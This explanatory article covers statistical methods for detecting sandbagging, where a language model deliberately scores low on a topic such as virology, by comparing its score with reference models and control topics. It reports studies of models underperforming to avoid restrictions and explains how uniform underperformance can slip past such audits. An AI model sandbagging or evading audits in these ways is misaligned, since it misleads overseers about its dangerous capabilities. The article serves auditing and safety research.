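# Judging a language model's low score on one topic against reference models and its own general capability

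## What the comparison asks and what it can show

A language model's test score is the usual evidence of what the model knows, but auditors sometimes suspect that a model is scoring low on purpose. One way to investigate is to estimate what the model should have scored, using other models' results and its own results in other subjects, and then measure how far its actual score falls below that estimate.

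Suppose a model answers 75% of questions correctly across a range of academic subjects but only 55% on virology. Virology matters to the auditor because a model with extensive knowledge of it could help someone do harm, and a developer who believes the model has little such knowledge may release it with weaker safeguards. The auditor can't tell from those two scores alone whether the 55% is suspicious. The virology questions may be hard for every model, this model's training data may have included little virology, or the model may be able to answer correctly but give wrong answers anyway.

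### Sandbagging and incidental weakness

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes two situations. A model may hide a dangerous capability to avoid deployment restrictions, or it may hold back effort on work that safety depends on, such as security review or alignment research. Such work rarely has known correct answers, so a human or a weaker model judges the result. Comparing scores requires known correct answers, so it suits the search for hidden capabilities.

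The intent can come from the developer or from the model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility that a developer might train a model to fail certain questions so that it gets through a safety review. A model might also underperform without such training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after experimenters told them that high scores would trigger restrictions. Such underperformance can be selective. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that leading models could do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general scores, as Cacioli recounts in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026).

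Incidental weakness is a low topic score with no intent behind it. If the training data held little virology, 55% may be the best the model can do. Taylor and colleagues also mention an intermediate case, in which a developer tries to make a model forget a dangerous skill but does it too shallowly, so the skill remains hidden in the model. They count this as sandbagging that training has instilled by mistake. Under the stricter definition it is not sandbagging, because nobody meant the test to mislead, but in either case an auditor can't tell from the low score what the model can do.

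Underperformance is always relative to ability, and the ability may be unknown. *Propensities Please* (2026) makes this point and describes an experiment that avoids the problem. The experimenters gave a fine-tuned version of the language model Kimi K2.6 a set of harmless tasks, first plainly and then in a second condition. There, they told the model that the tasks were a stand-in for a dangerous-capability test and that models with more than ten right answers would have capabilities removed. In this condition they counted only the questions the model had answered correctly in the plain one, so they measured any fall from a demonstrated level. Some of the fall would be bad luck, since the model had a single attempt at each task. An auditor who receives a finished model has no such baseline, because the model may hold back on every virology question, so the auditor has to estimate its ability.

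### Two baselines

The auditor can start the estimate from the same model's scores on other topics or from other models' scores on the same topic. Control topics are the other topics, which the auditor has no reason to suspect. Reference models are the other models, which the auditor presumes are not underperforming on the topic on purpose.

A model's own average is a misleading baseline for its score on one topic when the topic is hard or the questions are bad. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang (2024) used standard prompts to run a range of models on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. Claude 3 Opus scored 84.6% overall but 58% on the virology questions, and GPT-4 scored 82.4% overall but 60% on virology. Both fell further below their own averages than the model in the invented case does, and an auditor who looked at either one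 alone might well have opened an inquiry.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang et al., 2024) compares ten leading models, all of which scored between 55% and 60% on virology because the test was faulty. Human experts checked 100 of the virology questions and found errors in 57. In more than half of those 57, the answer key was wrong. On the questions without errors, the same ten models scored between 86% and 93%.

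Other models' scores on the topic mislead for a different reason. A strong model ought to beat weaker ones, so a strong model that hides part of what it knows can still land above their average. These invented scores show both mistakes at once:

| | Control topics | Virology | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 75% | 55% | −20 points |
| Reference models (average) | 65% | 50% | −15 points |
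| Difference | +10 points | +5 points | **−5 points** |

An auditor who reads only the top row sees a drop of 20 points and worries. One who reads only the virology column sees a model 5 points better than its peers and stops worrying. Neither has it right. The reference models lose 15 points on virology too, so most of the drop belongs to the topic. And the suspect model leads by 10 points everywhere else, so a lead of 5 is smaller than it ought to be. The useful quantity is the difference of the differences:

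(55 − 75) − (50 − 65) = −20 + 15 = −5

Subtracting down the columns first gives the same result, 5 − 10 = −5. If the suspect model lost the usual 15 points on virology, it would score 75 − 15 = 60%, which is its expected score. The gap is the observed score minus the expected score, again −5 points here. A negative gap is a shortfall.

If the reference models averaged 62% on virology instead of 50%, the suspect model would trail them by 7 points, which sounds modest. But their virology score would be only 3 points below their general score, while the suspect model's is 20 points below. Its expected virology score would therefore be 72%, and its shortfall 17 points. The same scores of 75% and 55% that were nearly ordinary against the original reference average would be strange against this one.

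Economists use this subtraction, which they call difference in differences, to estimate the effects of policies. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy, and economists' main worry is that this might not hold. The same worry applies here, where the assumption is that the suspect model, answering as well as it could, would lose as many points on virology as the reference models do. Stronger models might, for instance, lose fewer points on a hard topic than weaker ones. The simple subtraction would then set the expected score too low for a suspect model stronger than the reference models, and hide part of its shortfall.

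### Logit, residual and prediction interval

Subtracting percentages works tolerably in the middle of the scale and badly near the ends. A model that goes from 50% to 55% gets rid of one mistake in ten. A model that goes from 90% to 95% gets rid of half its mistakes, yet both have gained 5 points. The logit corrects for this. It is the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

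A score of 50% means even odds and a logit of 0. At 75%, the odds are 3 to 1 and the logit is 1.10. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 logits, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75. The logit scale has no upper or lower limit, so an auditor who makes a prediction in logits and converts it back to a percentage never gets a score above 100%. The choice of scale matters a little even for mid-range scores. With logits, the table above gives an expected score of about 62%, compared with 60% from plain subtraction.

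A residual is an observed score minus a predicted one, so the gap is the suspect model's residual. Reference models have residuals too, because no model scores exactly as predicted, even when it isn't underperforming on purpose. For example, one was trained on more medical text and another on more legal text. The standard deviation of the reference models' residuals, called the residual spread, shows how large a typical miss is. A shortfall of 17 points means little if reference models routinely miss by 15.

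A prediction interval uses the residual spread to give a range of scores within which one new, ordinary model should fall with a stated probability, often 95%. If the residual spread is 6 points, there are many reference models, and their residuals follow a bell curve, the 95% interval extends about 12 points either side of the expected score. A score of 55% is then inside the interval for a model expected to score 60% (48% to 72%), but below it for a model expected to score 72% (60% to 84%). Even so, about one ordinary model in forty would fall below its interval by chance.

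Adding reference models narrows a prediction interval only until it reaches the spread among individual models, because the suspect model is a single model with its own quirks. A confidence interval for an average, which is easily confused with a prediction interval, keeps shrinking as the auditor adds reference models.

### Shortfalls that the comparison misses

The comparison can reveal a shortfall only if it is larger in the suspect model than in the reference models. If all of them share the weakness, the gap comes out near zero. That is the right result for MMLU virology, where bad questions lowered every model's score. But if the reference models were also sandbagging on virology, a deliberate 55% would look normal, however carefully the gap was calculated.

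A model can also avoid detection by lowering all its scores together. For example, a model that could score 75% on the control topics and 60% on virology might give just enough wrong answers to score 60% and 45%. Its virology score is still 15 points below its control score, as it is for the reference models in the table, so its gap is zero and it looks like a weaker model with an ordinary profile. The UK AI Security Institute considered this possibility in the auditing game that Taylor and colleagues describe, where the team that built the hidden sandbaggers made one of them underperform broadly.

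*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. The paper used HarmBench, a set of harmful requests on which a refusal counts as the right answer. In a system prompt, the researchers told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. This distorted scores upward, making the models look safer, but the problem of spotting the distortion is the same as with a lowered score. Sometimes the instruction covered every request, sometimes only the model's weakest category of harm, and sometimes only requests that contained a trigger phrase.

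The researchers then checked whether each model's pattern of answers fitted its own estimated ability, using a cutoff that wrongly flags 10% of genuine models. The check caught 90% of the runs that distorted one category and 97% of those that depended on the trigger phrase, but only 35% of those that distorted everything. Uniform distortion had moved the models' estimated ability by a median of 1.69 logits, equivalent to the difference between a probability of 50% and one of 84%. Comparing each model's estimated ability with its earlier estimate flagged 84% of those runs.

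An auditor without trustworthy earlier results cannot make that second check. The figures may also overstate how well the method works, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used models that followed a prompt rather than models trained to evade detection.

### A gap and the reason for it

A score by itself points to intent only when it is well below chance. Neuropsychologists who suspect a patient of faking an impairment use forced-choice questions, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies the method to language models. Someone who does not know the answers will score at about chance. To score well below it, a person has to know the right answers and avoid them. Chance is 25% on questions with four options, so a score of 55% is far too high for this argument to apply.

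A score above chance does not rule out deliberate underperformance either. Cacioli instructed three small models to underperform on 2,000 questions with ten options each. Two of them barely complied. The third, Llama-3-8B, fell from 38.0% to 21.7%, still about twice what guessing would give, so its score looked like partial ignorance. Rather than avoiding the right answers, it mostly chose options in the middle of the list, especially option E, largely regardless of their content.

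The size of a gap doesn't reveal its cause, and very large gaps can have mundane explanations. In the results that Gema and colleagues compiled, two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 37% and 40% on MMLU's questions about human sexuality, while the other eight models scored between 86% and 94%. When the researchers tested the models again on error-free questions from the same subject, the two Gemini versions scored 94% and 95%, while GPT-4 fell from 91% to 43%. Swings of that size in both directions look more like trouble with how the tests ran, or with filters and refusals, than like Google's and OpenAI's models each hiding their knowledge of the subject in one of the two tests. But an auditor with only the first set of results would have seen a shortfall of about 50 points and could not have inferred a motive from it.

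## How well a model's general scores predict its score on one topic

An expected score is only as reliable as the link between a model's general capability and its results on the topic. An auditor can estimate a model's virology score from its law, physics and history scores only if models that do well on those subjects also tend to do well on virology. Researchers have found a strong link between scores on different tests, but most of their evidence concerns whole benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) rather than single topics, and typical prediction errors rather than the large ones that could lead an auditor to make a false accusation.

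### One dominant factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The average correlation between such tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and a single general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the differences in performance. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in language models, using scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge from a public leaderboard. Many of the 3,862 models listed were slight variants of one another, so they kept only 591 reasonably distinct ones. Models that scored higher on one test tended to score higher on the others, and the analysis found a general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading. Models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network)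 tended to score higher on the general factor, though with diminishing returns.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed the benchmark scores of 77 models from 21 families, where a family is one developer's recipe used at several sizes. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for as much of the variation among models as possible. The first sum, roughly an overall average, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%.

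They then used these sums to predict results on other tests. In simplified form, their model has two parts:

logit(score) ≈ α + β · S

S ≈ ν + θ · log(C)

S is the model's measured capability and C is its training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. Each test has its own α and β, which are the same for every model. The values of ν and θ differ between families because developers use different data and methods. Capability rose steadily with the logarithm of compute within a family, but models from different families could have quite different capability at equal compute. Parameter count has the same problem, and it also ignores how much text the developer used for training. Benchmark scores reflect these differences, and they are available for commercial models whose developers keep size and compute secret.

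In their main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the relationship on 47 weaker models and used it to predict the results of 30 stronger ones. Predictions from measured capability were much more accurate than those from compute or model size. This is a good reason for an auditor to judge a suspect model's strength by its scores on control topics rather than by its size.

The general factor is also present in newer data, though it is less dominant. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the scores behind its Epoch Capabilities Index in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. At the time, the index combined 39 benchmarks into one number for each model. The first component accounted for about half the variation in the scores, compared with nearly 80% in the work by Ruan and colleagues. The percentages aren't directly comparable, since Epoch used newer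 and harder benchmarks and had to estimate many missing scores.

Epoch's second component was barely distinguishable from what random data would produce, but it was easy to interpret. Models scored high on it if they were relatively good at operating a computer and working as agents, and relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why the title refers to "Claudiness". An auditor who compared a Claude model only with OpenAI's models could therefore find a shortfall in advanced mathematics even if no model was deliberately underperforming.

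Epoch AI has also published correlations between pairs of benchmarks, based on how each benchmark ranks the models. The median was 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category. (One paragraph of Epoch's page swaps these two medians.) Even correlations this high leave much room for error. If two tests have a correlation of r, knowing a model's score on one reduces the spread of its likely scores on the other to √(1 − r²) times its original size. A correlation of 0.68 leaves 73% of the spread, and one of 0.79 leaves 61%. The formula is only approximate for correlations based on rankings, but it shows why an auditor needs more than one control topic.

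Epoch warns that the correlations also depend on which models are compared. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Those two would rank in the same order on almost any test, which raises the correlation. An auditor compares a suspect model with models of similar capability, whose ranking is much less certain.

### Predicting a missing score

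In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) developed BenchPress, which predicts a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. They wanted to save the cost of running every test, but an auditor has to make the same kind of prediction. They collected published scores from release announcements, technical documents and leaderboards, dropped the models and benchmarks with few results, and arranged the rest in a table of 84 models by 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of the cells contain a score.

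Two factors per model worked best for predicting benchmark scores that had been hidden as a test. The first is general capability, and every benchmark counts towards it in the same direction. The second separates models that are relatively good at coding and long documents from those relatively good at web searching and competition mathematics.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also took blocks of the table with no missing scores and found that two components explained over 90% of the variation in each. This is weaker evidence than the test with hidden scores, because most of the blocks are small. One contains 13 benchmarks but only six models. After subtracting each benchmark's average, six models can differ in at most five independent ways, so two components would explain a large share of the variation in almost any block that size.

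To make a prediction, BenchPress first converts percentages to logits and rescales each benchmark so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then fits this formula to the known scores:

predicted score = x̄ + (x̄ₘ − x̄) + (x̄ᵦ − x̄) + uₘ · vᵦ

Here x̄ is the average of all known scores, x̄ₘ is the model's average and x̄ᵦ is the benchmark's average. The last term corrects for models that suit a benchmark unusually well or badly. Each model has a pair of numbers, uₘ, and each benchmark has a pair, vᵦ. The correction is the product of the first numbers plus the product of the second. To find the pairs, the method solves for the models' numbers while holding the benchmarks' numbers fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats. A penalty on large values limits how much the method fits noise. The method then converts the prediction back to a percentage.

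Without the correction, this method is close to the subtraction in the virology table above, except that it measures a model's lead in standard deviations. Suppose models average 60% on a virology test, which is a logit of 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.8 logits. A suspect model that usually scores one standard deviation above average has a predicted logit of 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, or 77%. If models with similar strengths and weaknesses do a little worse on virology, the correction might subtract a quarter of a standard deviation, lowering the prediction to 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1.0, or 73%.

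Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested their method by hiding half of each model's scores at a time and predicting them from the rest of the table. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points when guessing the benchmark's average for every model.

A cleverer algorithm probably wouldn't improve much on this. Several other methods had median errors between 4.6 and 4.7 points. The language model GPT-5.5 had a median error of 4.7 points when given the scores of five similar models with all names removed.

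Better data might improve predictions more. Developers run the tests behind published scores in different ways, and changing the testing software alone can move a score by more than 5 points. An auditor can avoid that problem by testing every model under the same conditions. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos applied BenchPress to results from HELM, the project behind Mai and Liang's MMLU scores, the median error fell to 2.9 points. Some of that improvement came from the HELM scores being easier to predict, since guessing each benchmark's median was off by only 4.1 points.

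The model an auditor suspects will often be new, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested that case. For each of 27 models, they predicted its scores using only models released earlier and a few of its own scores. The error for the median model was 9.20 points when they used one of its own scores, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

These three figures make the method look more accurate than it is, because each revealed score counts as a prediction with zero error. Grok 3 Beta, for instance, had only 21 known scores. After ten were revealed, nearly half the errors in its median were zeros, so its reported error of 0.5 points was roughly the smallest of the 11 errors on scores that hadn't been revealed. The distortion is smaller for models with many known scores. The three models with more than 60 known scores had reported errors of 4.2, 4.2 and 5.7 points after ten reveals, which are more realistic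 figures for an auditor to plan with than 2.57.

### Large errors and unusual models

A median error of 4.6 points means half the predictions are off by more than that. An auditor needs to know how often an ordinary model falls 15 or 20 points below its expected score, which can't be worked out from the median.

The prediction intervals in the appendix to *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* give a better answer. To construct them, Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a small model to estimate how far off each prediction was likely to be, taking into account how much different prediction methods disagreed and how much data supported the prediction. They then used held-out predictions to scale these estimates so that the intervals would contain a chosen share of the true scores. The table compares the widths of their intervals with the widths expected if the errors had the same median but followed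 a bell curve.

| Share of scores the interval should contain | Width in BenchPress | Width under a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19.6 points | 17.5 points |
| 90% | 27.0 points | 22.4 points |
| 95% | 35.4 points | 26.7 points |

The comparison is rough, because the BenchPress intervals are wider for some predictions than for others. Still, the difference grows towards the bottom of the table, so large misses are more common than you would expect from the typical error. An auditor who calculated a 95% interval from the 4.6-point median error by assuming a bell curve would make it about a quarter too narrow, and would wrongly flag too many models.

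In the virology case above, a model with an expected score of 72% got 55%. With a residual spread of 6 points, that was clearly outside the 95% interval. With errors like those of BenchPress, the 90% interval would run from about 58% to 86%, and the 95% interval from about 54% to 90%. The model's score would then be outside the 90% interval and just inside the 95% interval, making it worth a second look but weak grounds for suspicion.

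Predictability also depends heavily on the model. The typical error varied about 40-fold across the 84 models. The median error was below 15% of the true score for 74 of them, but much higher for a few. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, a model's scores can't be predicted reliably if no other model in the table has a similar pattern of scores. For a model much stronger than all those available for comparison, they recommend the method of Ruan and colleagues, which was designed to extrapolate from weaker models to stronger ones.

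Auditors may well be asked to examine a model that is new, unusually strong or built in an unusual way. These are the cases where a large gap between predicted and actual scores is most likely to have an innocent explanation. However, an auditor can estimate in advance how reliable a prediction is. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only the fifth of predictions that their error estimates rated most reliable, the median error fell to 1.8 points.

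### From whole benchmarks to single subjects

Scores on a topic such as virology are harder to predict than scores on a broad benchmark, partly because the topic has fewer questions and luck therefore affects the score more. A model that would get 55% right in the long run will usually score between 45% and 65% on a test of 100 questions. MMLU's subjects have between 100 and 1,534 questions each. With 1,534 questions, that range narrows to about 2.5 points either side of 55%.

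The other reason is that a broad benchmark averages out a model's peculiarities. Suppose a model's strengths and weaknesses in individual subjects typically move its score by 6 points up or down. Over 57 unrelated subjects, these would mostly cancel, and the average would typically move by only 0.8 points. A score on a single subject would keep the full 6-point variation. More questions would reduce the effect of luck, but a model that is weak in virology will still score low however many virology questions it answers.

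*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) used the scores of 5,452 models on MMLU's 57 subjects to test how well a few subjects could predict the rest for held-out models. Predictions from one well-chosen subject explained 86% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.86), and predictions from five explained 92%. Five subjects picked at random did nearly as well, at 89%, as one would expect if all the subjects mostly reflect general capability.

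An R² of 0.92 is encouraging, but the predictions are less precise than that figure suggests. It leaves 8% of the variance unexplained, and because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, the prediction errors have a standard deviation about 28% as large as that of the scores. If the models' scores on a subject had a standard deviation of 20 points, the predictions would typically be off by about 5.7 points.

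R² also depends on how varied the models are. Smola's set includes very weak models and fairly strong ones, so general capability explains most of the differences between them. An auditor's reference models may be much closer in capability. If their virology scores had a standard deviation of only 8 points and the predictions were still off by 5.7, R² would drop to 0.5. The predictions would be just as accurate, but only modestly better than predicting the average score for every model.

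Smola's figures pool all the subjects, so they don't show how predictable virology is. Some subjects were clearly less typical than others. One of his methods picked five subjects. Of these, professional psychology was the best predictor for 27 of the remaining 52, while college mathematics and abstract algebra were the best for none. The method had picked those two because its earlier picks predicted them worst. When Smola held back a whole family of related models, his predictions for that family were usually less accurate. The same may be true of a suspect model if its developer has no other models in the comparison.

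Smola also tried an earlier version of the BenchPress table, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks. Predictions from five selected benchmarks almost completely failed there, with R² between −0.30 and 0.12 across the seven selection methods he compared. Too few models had scores on the same benchmarks for him to estimate the correlations. These results don't contradict the 4.6-point median error, because R² depends on squared errors, so a few very bad predictions can lower it sharply while barely affecting the median. Smola also used a different method and fewer of each model's scores.

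Nothing in the data indicated the failure, which is more worrying for an auditor. For one selection, the estimated correlations implied an R² of 0.76, but the actual R² on held-out models was −0.09, slightly worse than guessing the average. On the complete MMLU data, the two figures agreed almost exactly. An auditor should check a method's accuracy on reference models that were not used in the fitting, rather than rely on the method's own estimate.

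### Why one factor dominates

The evidence so far shows that scores move together, but not why. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations, which it calls "deep" and "contingent".

The deep explanation for why scores rise together is that a single underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can raise only that ability, and raising it makes the model better at everything. The contingent explanation is that models have many separate abilities, each of which takes separate work to improve. Scores rise together because customers want models that are good at many things, so developers work on all of these abilities at once.

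If the deep explanation is right, a large gap on one topic is surprising. A model that is strong in chemistry, medicine and biology should also be strong in virology. If it isn't, there must be a specific cause, which could be sandbagging, a fault in the test, or deliberate removal of the material from the training data. If the contingent explanation is right, a large gap may mean only that the developer never worked on the topic. This is plausible for virology, since few customers pay for it and some developers would prefer their models to know less about it.

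Epoch leans slightly towards the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on coding and agent tasks, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data, which would make less sense if improvement in one area carried over to all the others. Epoch doesn't consider either point conclusive. It suggests testing models on something unusual to see whether the results still follow general capability, but outsiders can't be sure what is unusual for a model because they don't know what was in its training data.

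In his Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies was largely a stand-in for model size. Large models do better than small ones on nearly everything, so any analysis that mixes sizes will find one big factor. When he included size in his statistical model, the dominant factor disappeared, and his capability estimates predicted results on new benchmarks better than those of Ruan and colleagues did. If he is right, the general factor explains much less about the differences between models of similar size, which are the models an auditor is most likely to compare.

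Each of the three accounts may be partly true, to a degree that varies by subject. General ability probably helps more on questions a model can reason through than on questions that depend on a fact it may not have seen in training. Scores on a virology test made up mostly of obscure facts would then depend more on what the training data happened to include than scores on a test of experimental reasoning, so an auditor should expect larger innocent gaps on the fact-heavy test.

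Benchmark scores look much the same under the deep and contingent explanations, so an auditor can't tell from correlations which is right. Under the deep explanation, the residual spread on chemistry or medicine would be a fair guide to the spread on virology, but under the contingent one it might be far too small, because developers could have given similar attention to chemistry and very different amounts to virology. It is therefore safer to measure the spread on virology itself, with reference models from several developers.

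## Choosing the questions, the control topics and the reference models

An auditor who already knows the scores can often find control topics and reference models that make a suspicion look justified, and others that make it look unfounded. The auditor should therefore choose the topic first, then the control topics and reference models, all before testing the suspect model.

### Writing the plan before seeing scores

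The plan has to define what the topic covers, such as whether virology includes vaccine design and the immune response to infection. If the auditor decides this after seeing which questions the model got wrong, those mistakes are likely to influence the decision. The plan should also list the control topics and reference models, the formula for the expected score, the cutoff for a suspicious gap, and the rules for marking refusals and unfinished answers.

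Naming a single topic matters because almost every ordinary model is unusually weak at something. On any one topic, about one ordinary model in forty falls below its 95% interval. If an auditor checks all 57 MMLU subjects and the gaps are independent, an ordinary model has a 76% chance of falling below at least one interval (1 − 0.975⁵⁷). An auditor who has to search many topics therefore needs a stricter cutoff. The simplest correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of topics, which for 57 topics raises the cutoff from about 2 residual spreads to about 3.3. If the residual spread is 6 points, a shortfall must then reach about 20 points to count, instead of 12. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models' scores, corrects for all the comparisons made, including any that a user might prefer not to report.

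Auditors often suspect a shortfall because the model scored low on the topic. They can't also use that score as the test, because they noticed it for being low, and it is probably partly due to bad luck. New questions on the same topic solve this, because a real shortfall should lower the score again, while bad luck usually won't recur.

### How many questions to ask

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The auditor wants to know what share of the whole pool the model would get right. The standard error is the typical distance between that share and the observed score. When each answer is simply right or wrong, it is

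SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the score and n is the number of questions. At 55% correct, 100 questions give √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100), or 5.0 points. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

Luck with the questions comes on top of the real differences between ordinary models. Suppose those differences would leave a residual spread of 6 points even on a test of unlimited length. The two sources of error combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

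| Questions | Standard error at 55% | Combined with a 6-point spread | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 7.8 points | ±15 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 7.0 points | ±14 points |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 6.5 points | ±13 points |

Even with unlimited questions, the interval would only narrow to ±12 points. An auditor who has 400 good virology questions should probably put any further effort into the control topics and reference models.

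All the models should answer the same questions. If the set happens to be hard, it is hard for the reference models too, and much of the effect cancels out when their scores are compared. The standard errors in the table are therefore somewhat too large for judging a gap.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) works through Miller's formula for planning a test of two models on shared questions. Under its assumptions, an evaluator needs about 969 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so a 10-point difference would take 87. If each model answers once, each answer is scored right or wrong, and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, a 10-point difference would take nearer 200. These calculations account for chance in the selection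 of questions, but not for the differences between ordinary models.

Related questions measure a model's score less precisely than the same number of independent ones. Miller recalculated the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores to allow for this. The standard error was 1.9 times as large on a set of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and three times as large on a reading test with many questions about each passage. At three times the standard error, 400 questions are only as precise as about 44 independent ones. An auditor who writes five questions from each virology paper will therefore get a less precise score than the same number of independent questions would give.

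Asking each question several times also reduces the variance of the score, up to a point. In an example of Miller's, the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the variance, as doubling the number of questions would. Unlimited answers would remove only two thirds of the original variance, because the rest comes from which questions are on the test.

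The quality of the questions matters as much as their number, as the errors in MMLU's virology questions showed. Experts can check the answer key, and records of models' individual answers can help them choose which questions to check. If strong models keep missing a question that weak ones get right, the key may be wrong. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish such records routinely and introduces an archive with more than 10 million answers from 444 models.

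Difficulty also affects how much information a question gives about a language model's ability. In the item response model that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, this information is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the language model's chance of answering correctly. A question with a 90% chance of a correct answer gives about a third as much information as one with a 50% chance. If the auditor drops questions that are too easy or too hard, they should use only the reference models' answers to choose which ones, because selecting on the suspect model's answers would change the score being judged.

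### Control topics

Control topics should make the same demands of a model as the disputed topic, apart from subject knowledge. Format is the easiest of these demands to overlook. In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) used much the same comparison to look for scores that were too high, which can happen when test questions leak into training data. They used 20 reference models to learn how scores on two similar benchmarks were related, then predicted a model's score on one from its score on the other.

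Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 59% on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, which was 36 points more than its results on another mathematics test, MathQA, had suggested. GSM8k lets a model write out its reasoning, while MathQA, as the researchers ran it, was multiple choice and required an immediate answer. They suspected that this difference affected Phi-2 more than most models because it is small and its training had focused on reasoning. An auditor who had used GSM8k as the control and MathQA as the disputed topic would have found a large shortfall in a model that wasn't sandbagging.

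The controls should also be about as hard as the disputed topic. If nearly every model scores 95% on them, they can't distinguish a strong model from an average one. They should measure the same kind of skill, too. A virology test of obscure facts needs controls on other obscure facts, perhaps in botany or geology, rather than logic puzzles.

A subject's name is a poor guide to how useful it will be as a control. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores on 43 benchmarks and found no detectable change in accuracy when they removed all the other benchmarks in the target's category. Their errors grew when they removed benchmarks whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.85 with the target's. An auditor can calculate each control's correlation with virology across the reference models and prefer the controls that predict virology well.

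The estimate of general capability must exclude the disputed topic, because a low score there also lowers the expected score. Suppose the auditor averages five topics, including virology, and the model is hiding 17 points on virology. The average falls by 3.4 points and the expected score by about as much, so the gap shrinks from 17 points to about 13.6. With 57 equally weighted subjects, the average would fall by only 0.3 points. But a published index may give a few tests much more weight, so the auditor should find out what it contains.

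The effect also appears in real data. In the HarmBench experiment by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, even the instructions that covered only some of the requests moved the models' estimated overall ability by 0.24 to 0.35 logits, or 6 to 9 percentage points near the middle of the scale.

A control topic that is too close to virology causes a similar problem. Microbiology overlaps with virology, so a model that holds back on dangerous biology may hold back on both. If the model loses 17 points on virology and 10 on microbiology, an auditor whose only control is microbiology will see a shortfall of about 7 points. Distant subjects avoid this problem, but their scores tend to predict virology scores less well.

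Naming two sets of controls in advance is a reasonable compromise. The near set might contain anatomy, nutrition and zoology, and the far set law, history and physics. If the gap is large against the far set and small against the near one, the model is either weak in biology generally or holding back on all of it. The scores won't show which, but the auditor will know to widen the investigation beyond virology.

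### Matching reference models to the suspect model

Parameter count is usually a poor basis for matching models, though it is the most obvious one. Developers had disclosed it for only 25 of the 84 models that Zeng and Papailiopoulos studied. Even a published figure can be ambiguous, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses about 22 billion at a time, so an auditor could match it with models of either size.

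Training compute is often secret too, and as Ruan and colleagues found, developers differ in how much capability they get from it.

Release dates are public and can help in choosing reference models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos sorted their models by date and predicted the newest third twice, from the oldest third and then from the middle third, using three known scores for each new model. The middle third gave better predictions (p = 0.002, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about twice in a thousand tries if recency didn't matter). But matching by date alone is crude, because a developer may release its largest and smallest models on the same day.

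The best available way to choose reference models is by measured capability, using models that score similarly to the target model across the control topics. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed every model whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the target model's, predictions got worse, with p below 0.001 for percentage errors and 0.004 for errors in points. They also tested whether large models are easier to predict than small ones and found no clear relation, but they had only 25 models, and this test doesn't settle whether matching by size works.

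The auditor should also leave virology out when matching reference models to the suspect model. Otherwise the closest matches will include models with the same weakness, and the suspect model's low score will seem normal.

Some reference models should be stronger than the suspect model and some weaker. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) studied methods that estimate a model's full benchmark score from a tenth of the questions. One of its tests fitted these methods on weaker models and applied them to the strongest 30%. All but one of the methods that relied on patterns among the weaker models then did worse than averaging the model's results on a random sample of questions. Predicting one topic from others is a different task, but it carries the same risk that a relationship found among weaker models may not hold among stronger ones.

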